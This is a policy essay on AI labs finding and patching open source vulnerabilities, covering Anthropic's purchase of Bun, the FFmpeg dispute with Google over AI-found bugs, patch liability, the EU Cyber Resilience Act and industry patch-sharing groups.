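Some labs now own open source projects. Anthropic (2025) announced that it was acquiring Bun, which runs and builds JavaScript software, and heise online's *Open-source toolkit* reported that the purchase was complete. Bun remains open source under the same permissive licence. Anthropic has a direct stake in Bun's security because Claude Code reaches millions of users as a Bun executable (The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR*).

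In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Astral, which makes the popular Python tools uv, Ruff and ty. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and OpenAI promised to support the tools after it closed. On 4 November, OpenAI also announced the purchase of Pierre, whose open source libraries it already used in its Codex app.

A project owned by an AI developer can get far more help than an independent one. Willison (2026) estimates that one huge AI-assisted change to Bun used Claude tokens worth about $165,000 at normal prices, which Bun's developers got free because they work at Anthropic. That is about a sixth of OpenAI's $1 million fund for open source.

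Ownership also changes who reviews a patch. Stenberg can refuse a fix that Anthropic sends to curl, but when Anthropic fixes Bun, its own employees decide whether to merge the change, when to release it and how severe the flaw was. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one participant worried about an Astral-run project that supplies ready-made copies of Python to many other tools. They thought it would be "a real problem" for one company to own something so important, and hoped the project would move to python.org.

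An open source licence limits the danger, since anyone can copy the code and continue the project elsewhere. But users would have to find new maintainers and move millions of installations. A lab that owns such a project should at least give some outsiders the right to merge changes and publish releases. It should also count fixes to its own projects separately from its contributions to other people's.

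### How far the interests align

The labs have good selfish reasons to do this work well. They build their products from open source code, and the attack on Axios showed how a weakness in that code can affect them. A bad patch is also embarrassing, because it stays in the project's public history with the sender's name on it. The Atlantic Council makes part of this argument, saying that supporting maintainers would reduce the AI companies' own risks.

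However, a lab can often protect itself without protecting anyone else. It can fix its private copy, switch off the vulnerable feature or run the program in isolation. The attacks that have hurt labs so far also give them little reason to hunt for bugs. The Atlantic Council notes that recent self-spreading attacks such as Shai-Hulud, which may have affected OpenAI, target maintainers' accounts and the systems that publish new releases. Fixing every bug in an image library doesn't stop an attacker who can log in as its maintainer and upload a malicious version. Paying for better account security might prevent more attacks than finding a 23-year-old bug, though it may be less impressive.

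Public inspection also has limits. Anyone can read a merged patch, but few people can tell whether it is correct, as Debian's OpenSSL mistake showed. And inspecting patches doesn't reveal flaws that the lab did not report.

Labs could reveal more without helping attackers. The Atlantic Council asks them for aggregate, anonymous data on the types of flaw they find, the cost of finding them, how secure different kinds of project are, and how often they contact maintainers. When the Council made this request in June, Anthropic had revealed details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries in its ledger. Most of the others were still within their disclosure period, but Anthropic could still have published averages.

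### A checklist for judging a programme

Few programmes will do well on every question here. The most important question is who can read the unreported findings, because outsiders have almost no way to find out except by asking. Maintainers deciding whether to take part can start with the questions about consent, patches and support.

| Question | A good answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
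| Did the project agree, and can it slow the programme down? | Maintainers set a limit on open reports and can stop them | The only choice is between one stream of reports and another |
| Who checks a patch before the maintainers see it? | A named engineer who understands the cause and will answer questions later | A model checked it, or a firm checked only that the bug exists |
| What happens to the lab's patches? | It publishes how many maintainers merged, edited, replaced or refused, and how many needed another fix | It publishes only findings, or only successes |
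| Who can read unreported findings? | A published list of the kinds of organisation, with an outside audit of access | The lab promises to be responsible but gives no details |
| Can a customer or government learn of a flaw before the maintainers? | No, apart from exceptions set out in writing | The policy does not mention it |
| How old is the backlog? | Counts by severity and age | A single total, or none |
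| Who pays the reviewers, and for what? | Fees do not depend on the verdict, and an independently paid firm rechecks a sample | The lab keeps the payment terms secret and quotes the firms as independent |
| Who gets the strongest model? | Written criteria, with places for unpaid maintainers | Customers and partners go first without a stated security reason |
| What is the support worth? | Cash, credits and engineers' time appear separately, and maintainers can choose | One large total that mixes them |
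| Can the project leave the lab's tools behind? | Its tests and scripts work with other models | They stop working when the free subscription ends |
| How does the lab choose targets? | Published criteria that give weight to public importance and lack of resources | Mostly famous projects, or ones that the lab uses or owns |
| Does the lab discourage bad reports by its ordinary users? | Its public models ask for evidence and check the project's rules | It sells tools for sorting reports but does nothing about the people sending them |

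## Who is responsible for fixing widely used code

In autumn 2025 the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg argued publicly with Google about who should fix the flaws Google's AI finds. Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC media player all use FFmpeg, which can decode several hundred video and audio formats, many of them obsolete.

### The FFmpeg dispute

In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, a format from the 1995 game Rebel Assault II. A specially crafted file could make the decoder write to memory it had already freed. Google sent a report but no patch. A day later, Niedermayer (2025) proposed three patches in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack* and credited Big Sleep with the discovery. Lauss (2025) replaced one of them with a more thorough version in *avcodec/sanm*, and FFmpeg merged the result that evening.

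According to Google (2014), in January 2012 Michael Niedermayer submitted the first fix for a bug the company had found by fuzzing FFmpeg. In *fuzzer and security issues*, written two weeks before the Smush fix, Niedermayer (2025) counted 17 open vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, several of which already had fixes. He asked for help and said the stream of security issues was one reason FFmpeg 8.0 was late.

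The argument became public in late October, when FFmpeg asked on X whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix the bugs it found. The project wanted patches or money from the companies. Its maintainers called such reports "CVE slop" (It's FOSS, *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*).

The flaw was more serious than its origin in an old game suggests. FFmpeg had a stronger case about who should fix it than about whether it mattered. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) warns that just checking whether a file is in this format could trigger the flaw, so an attacker might have been able to target a website that accepts video uploads. OSV's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) gives it a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, although press reports called it medium.

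Project Zero's early notices made the volunteers feel more pressure. Willis (2025), who announced them, defended them as a way to get fixes onto users' devices sooner. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard also defended them, arguing that publishing vulnerabilities serves the public even if it temporarily gives maintainers more work (Jacobs, *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*). Others pointed out that attackers with similar AI would soon find the same flaws (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

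These are good reasons to report and publish flaws, but they don't explain why Google sent no patch. Google DeepMind (2025) had announced CodeMender on 6 October, weeks before the argument.

In July 2026, Google began attaching CodeMender's patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge in their announcement that finding more vulnerabilities adds to maintainers' work, but they don't mention FFmpeg, so the dispute may not have caused the change. Google kept the early notices, and Google Project Zero was still adding new ones to its *Reporting Transparency* page in November 2026. By then, Google had faced the same problem as maintainers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, reports that the company paused its rewards for flaws in open source software after a "significant rise" in AI submissions.

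FFmpeg was much happier with Anthropic, which it thanked in April 2026 for "real patches" for a flaw that had been in the code for 16 years. When someone asked why it wasn't complaining about sloppy AI contributions, FFmpeg replied that the patches appeared to be written by humans (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

### Four answers to who owes the fix

#### The maintainers

One commenter in trollied's Hacker News thread *FFmpeg dealing with a security researcher* argued that whoever makes software has a duty to fix its security flaws. Maintainers know the code best, and nobody else can merge a fix. They also encourage people to rely on the software by offering it to the public.

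Volunteer maintainers never agreed to provide a service. If their duties grew with their number of users, publishing anything useful would be a serious personal risk. Some projects also have nobody left to do the work. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimates that between 16% and 40% of open source projects are retired or abandoned but still in use (Infosecurity Magazine).

Maintainers should be honest with users about what they support. Another commenter suggested that FFmpeg describe its hobby decoders as tools for preserving old video and as unsuitable for files from strangers. Turning those decoders off by default would protect more people, since few users read such warnings.

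If maintainers are responsible for fixing their code, a lab owes them only an accurate report and reasonable time to respond before it publishes the vulnerability. It should also accept "we don't support this" as an answer and help warn users instead of pressing for a fix.

#### The finder

The flaw existed before Google found it, and finding it was already a contribution, though it is natural to expect a fix from a company that had the money, the engineers and a patching tool. One commenter guessed that hiring someone with the skill to find the flaw would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If everyone who reported a flaw had to fix it, many students and independent researchers would stop reporting flaws, and some might sell them instead.

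That is a convincing reason not to impose the duty on every finder. A lab that scans thousands of projects is in a different position because it decides how many flaws to look for and how fast to report them. A single report takes an afternoon to handle, but a thousand can occupy a small project for a whole year, especially if the reports come with deadlines. A lab that finds flaws on this scale has a duty to help, because it has chosen to create work that it knows the maintainers cannot absorb.

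Sending patches only partly meets that duty. Suppose a maintainer needs *F* hours to write a fix and *R* hours to review the lab's patch, and the patch is wrong with probability *p*. If the maintainer catches every wrong patch and then starts again, the average time is *R* + *pF*. The patch therefore saves time only if

*R* < (1 − *p*)*F*.

If 20% of patches are wrong, roughly Team Atlanta's figure for the best agents, patches save time only when reviewing one takes less than 80% as long as writing a fix from scratch. If writing a fix takes five hours and reviewing a patch takes two, each flaw takes three hours on average instead of five. Even then, a thousand flaws would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

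DWeb (2026), which organised a meetup on protecting open source software, quotes Isaac Schlueter as saying that the cost of creating code had "essentially dropped to zero" but the cost of reviewing it had not dropped at all. A lab that wants to report a thousand flaws should therefore pay for reviewers whom the maintainers trust, or report fewer.

#### The companies that profit

Google also uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, so it had a second reason to help. Companies that earn money from open source code can usually afford to maintain it, and they would have to pay for a replacement if it disappeared. Zorz cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source.

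Companies can use the code for free because its developers chose a licence that allows it, but that is a poor reason for companies to expect free repairs as well. It is harder to say which company should pay, since each benefits if another does. A company can also protect itself without fixing anything upstream. According to a commenter in trollied's thread, Chrome enables only a handful of FFmpeg's decoders, so the Smush flaw probably posed little risk to Chrome users.

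Funding also tends to go to organisations that are already well funded. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation brought in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation brought in $2.4 million.

A lab that accepted this answer would pay every year to help maintain the libraries in its products, even if its models had found no flaws in them. Maintainers could plan around this funding, though it would attract less attention than a grant announcement.

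#### The public

A flaw in a widely used software library can harm people who have never heard of the library, such as patients at a hospital that attackers shut down. Governments pay for flood defences for similar reasons, and public funding may be the only realistic way to get abandoned code fixed when many small organisations use it.

If governments paid to fix widely used code, taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. Each government can also wait for another to pay, because people in every country use the code.

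In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as a planned clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open source software and critical infrastructure. The Defense Department is due to take part, so a lab that shares findings with such a body should insist that maintainers receive them no later than the body does.

#### Dividing the work

No single group can do all the work of fixing widely used code. Maintainers should decide what goes into the code, because they have to maintain it afterward. The companies that ship the code should pay for its ordinary upkeep, and a lab that finds large numbers of flaws should cover the extra work it causes. Public money is best spent on important code that nobody maintains. Labs both find flaws and ship open source code, so they should contribute in both roles.

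### When an AI-written patch fails years later

Open source licences generally provide code without any warranty, as far as the law allows. Suppose a project merges a lab's patch, and five years later attackers use a mistake in it to break into a home router. The router's owner probably has no claim under the licence against the project or the lab. The engineer who signed off on the patch certified only the right to submit it.

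The owner may have a claim against the router's manufacturer. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes a companion directive that makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products even when they were not at fault. A product can count as unsafe because it lacks a security update. The manufacturer chose to include the library, so it can't expect the customer to pursue whoever wrote the faulty line.

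This gives the injured customer someone to sue, but the project's maintainers still have to repair the code. They share some responsibility for the patch because they accepted it. The lab should help too, since it knew more about how its model wrote the patch and probably got some publicity from it.

A lab could promise to treat any fault in one of its past patches as urgent and to supply an engineer to help fix it. The lab should name a team as the contact, because the engineer who sent the patch may have left by the time someone finds a fault. The lab may also have retired the model, so it should keep a record of the model's name, the instructions it was given and the test results.

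### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the "manufacturer", meaning whoever markets the product under its own name, even for free.

Article 13(6) of the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open source component, to report it to whoever maintains the component and to address it in its own product. If the manufacturer has developed a fix for the component, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer.

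The article does not require a manufacturer to write a patch that the maintainers can merge. The manufacturer could instead protect its product by removing the vulnerable feature, and would then have little code to share. According to Sorena, a compliance guide, draft guidance from March 2026 limits the duty to flaws in the component itself, in the version the product uses.

An AI lab's position therefore depends on what it is doing.

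| What the lab does | Its likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Sends a patch to a project it doesn't run | Exempt as a contributor |
| Finds a flaw in code that it doesn't ship | No duty to report or fix the flaw |
| Sells an app or coding agent in the EU | Manufacturer, with duties that extend to the open source components inside |
| Offers a model only as an online service | Probably outside, unless a product such as an app needs the service to work |
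| Owns a free open source tool | Manufacturer if it makes money from the tool; possibly a steward if not |

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, and authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act. It can be hard to tell whether a lab makes money from a free tool, because the Act counts an intention to monetise, for example by using free software as a platform for selling other services. Anthropic might therefore be a manufacturer of Bun rather than its steward. If Anthropic sells Claude Code in the EU, it also has duties for the copy of Bun it contains.

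The Act would probably not have required Google to fix the Smush decoder. Google is the manufacturer of Chrome, but if Chrome doesn't include that decoder, that role doesn't bring the flaw under Article 13(6). The Act covers companies' responsibility for what they ship, but not the responsibility that comes from finding large numbers of flaws.

#### Authorities first, maintainers later

Most of the Act, including Article 13(6), applies from 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about it, more information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. All three go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

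The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that this reporting duty covers exploited flaws in third-party components, but not flaws that nobody can exploit in the manufacturer's own product. Suppose a company sells a storage device that runs PHP and learns that attackers are using a PHP flaw to break into it. The company must now tell the authorities within a day, but the Act won't require it to tell PHP's maintainers until December 2027.

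For these fifteen months, EU law requires companies to report some open source flaws to governments, but not to the people who can fix them. A responsible company would tell both at once. Labs that sell software in the EU could easily commit to doing so now.

### Why a merged patch may not protect anyone

FFmpeg fixed the Smush flaw in a day, but Ubuntu decided not to backport the fix to releases 22.04, 24.04 and 25.10, calling it "too intrusive". The fix altered only about 35 lines in one file, so presumably the decoder had changed so much since those releases that the packagers would have had to rework the fix and risk breaking something.

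Applications built from many open source components take even longer to update because, as Zorz explains, each component needs its own patch and release, one after another. If a library, a framework that includes it, an application and a device manufacturer each take 30 days, the device's owner waits 120 days. Some products never get the fix. A commenter in trollied's thread recalled that Cellebrite, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, had shipped a nine-year-old build of FFmpeg.

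A lab could help by backporting fixes to the versions that the main distributions still support and testing each backport. The work is repetitive and brings little publicity, but a model can do much of it, and it may protect more people than finding another vulnerability would.

#### The groups that distribute fixes

Several groups formed in 2026 to get fixes to users faster. The table draws on Infosecurity Magazine's comparison.

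| Group | Who provides the money or staff | Who gets the fixes first | How fixes reach the original project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat, which have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers | Customers | Red Hat coordinates with the project before building the fix |
| Athena | Chainguard and its partners | Members, as private builds | Coordinated disclosure after members have protection |
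| OSERA | Banks and other financial firms | Members, at first through a private repository | Through Akrites, or a public fork if the project can't take the fix |
| Akrites | Member companies, which pay fees and lend one to ten engineers each | The original project | Engineers send the maintainers a patch during an embargo |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia and other members | Not applicable so far | It shares security tools and guidelines rather than patches |

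Lightwell's premium service is for companies that run a specific older version of a package and can't easily upgrade. The customer supplies a vulnerability report, and Red Hat backports the fix and delivers a signed build. IBM also offers a separate stream of signed builds free to more than 185 universities and 100 nonprofits and think tanks. Athena grew out of requests from two banks that had used frontier models to find more flaws than they could fix.

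In OSERA's pilot, financial firms shared the cost of backporting fixes to four Java frameworks. The group plans to maintain such fixes for 12 or 24 months. The Open Secure AI Alliance is harder to compare because its purpose is still vague. Robinson, also the chief technology officer of Akrites, said he was waiting for Nvidia and his own boss to work out what it is.

Akrites has the best design for non-members because it aims to get fixes into the original projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belong to it. Anyone who reports a flaw must submit a patch, and Akrites engineers test the patches and remove duplicates. Robinson estimates that 30% of reports are duplicates. But members decide which issues get priority, so fixes for a library that matters mostly to small charities may still be delayed.

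Robinson also wants the system to produce "dozens to hundreds" of patches a day. If each takes two hours to review, 100 a day would occupy 25 full-time reviewers. The engineers members lend to Akrites can write and test patches, but they can't replace maintainers who know the code.

#### Do private fixes reach everyone else?

All of these patching groups say they work with the original projects, but Athena's members get protection before maintainers publish a fix for everyone. A short head start can be reasonable, especially for companies that protect many other people's systems. However, a private build can reveal the flaw, as Chainguard's early PHP builds did. The more members a group has, the more likely someone is to leak or misuse that information.

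If a bank pays to backport a fix to a five-year-old version that the project no longer supports, the maintainers may not want the patch, but they still need to know about the flaw if the current version has it too. OSERA's public forks are a good solution for the old code because people outside the group can use them.

Open source licences do not guarantee that a fix gets back to the project. Many let a company keep its changes private. Even the GPL generally requires a company to give the source code only to people who receive the program, though those people may pass it on.

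From December 2027, Article 13(6) will require manufacturers to report a vulnerability "upon identifying" it, which arguably rules out giving customers private fixes for weeks before telling the maintainers. But a bank that uses a library only in its internal systems is not a manufacturer of those systems, so it can fix its own copy without reporting the vulnerability.

The labs could close much of this gap by contractually requiring their customers to report flaws upstream. Anthropic and OpenAI could start with Athena's members, who find flaws with models they get through Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. The contract could set a deadline for each report and require members to include any fix they have written.

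Each group should also publish how many fixes it has given members, how many it has sent to the original projects, and the typical delay between the two. According to Lorenc, Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July, but that number doesn't show how many fixes reached people outside the group. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that the real proof would be public evidence of disclosures.
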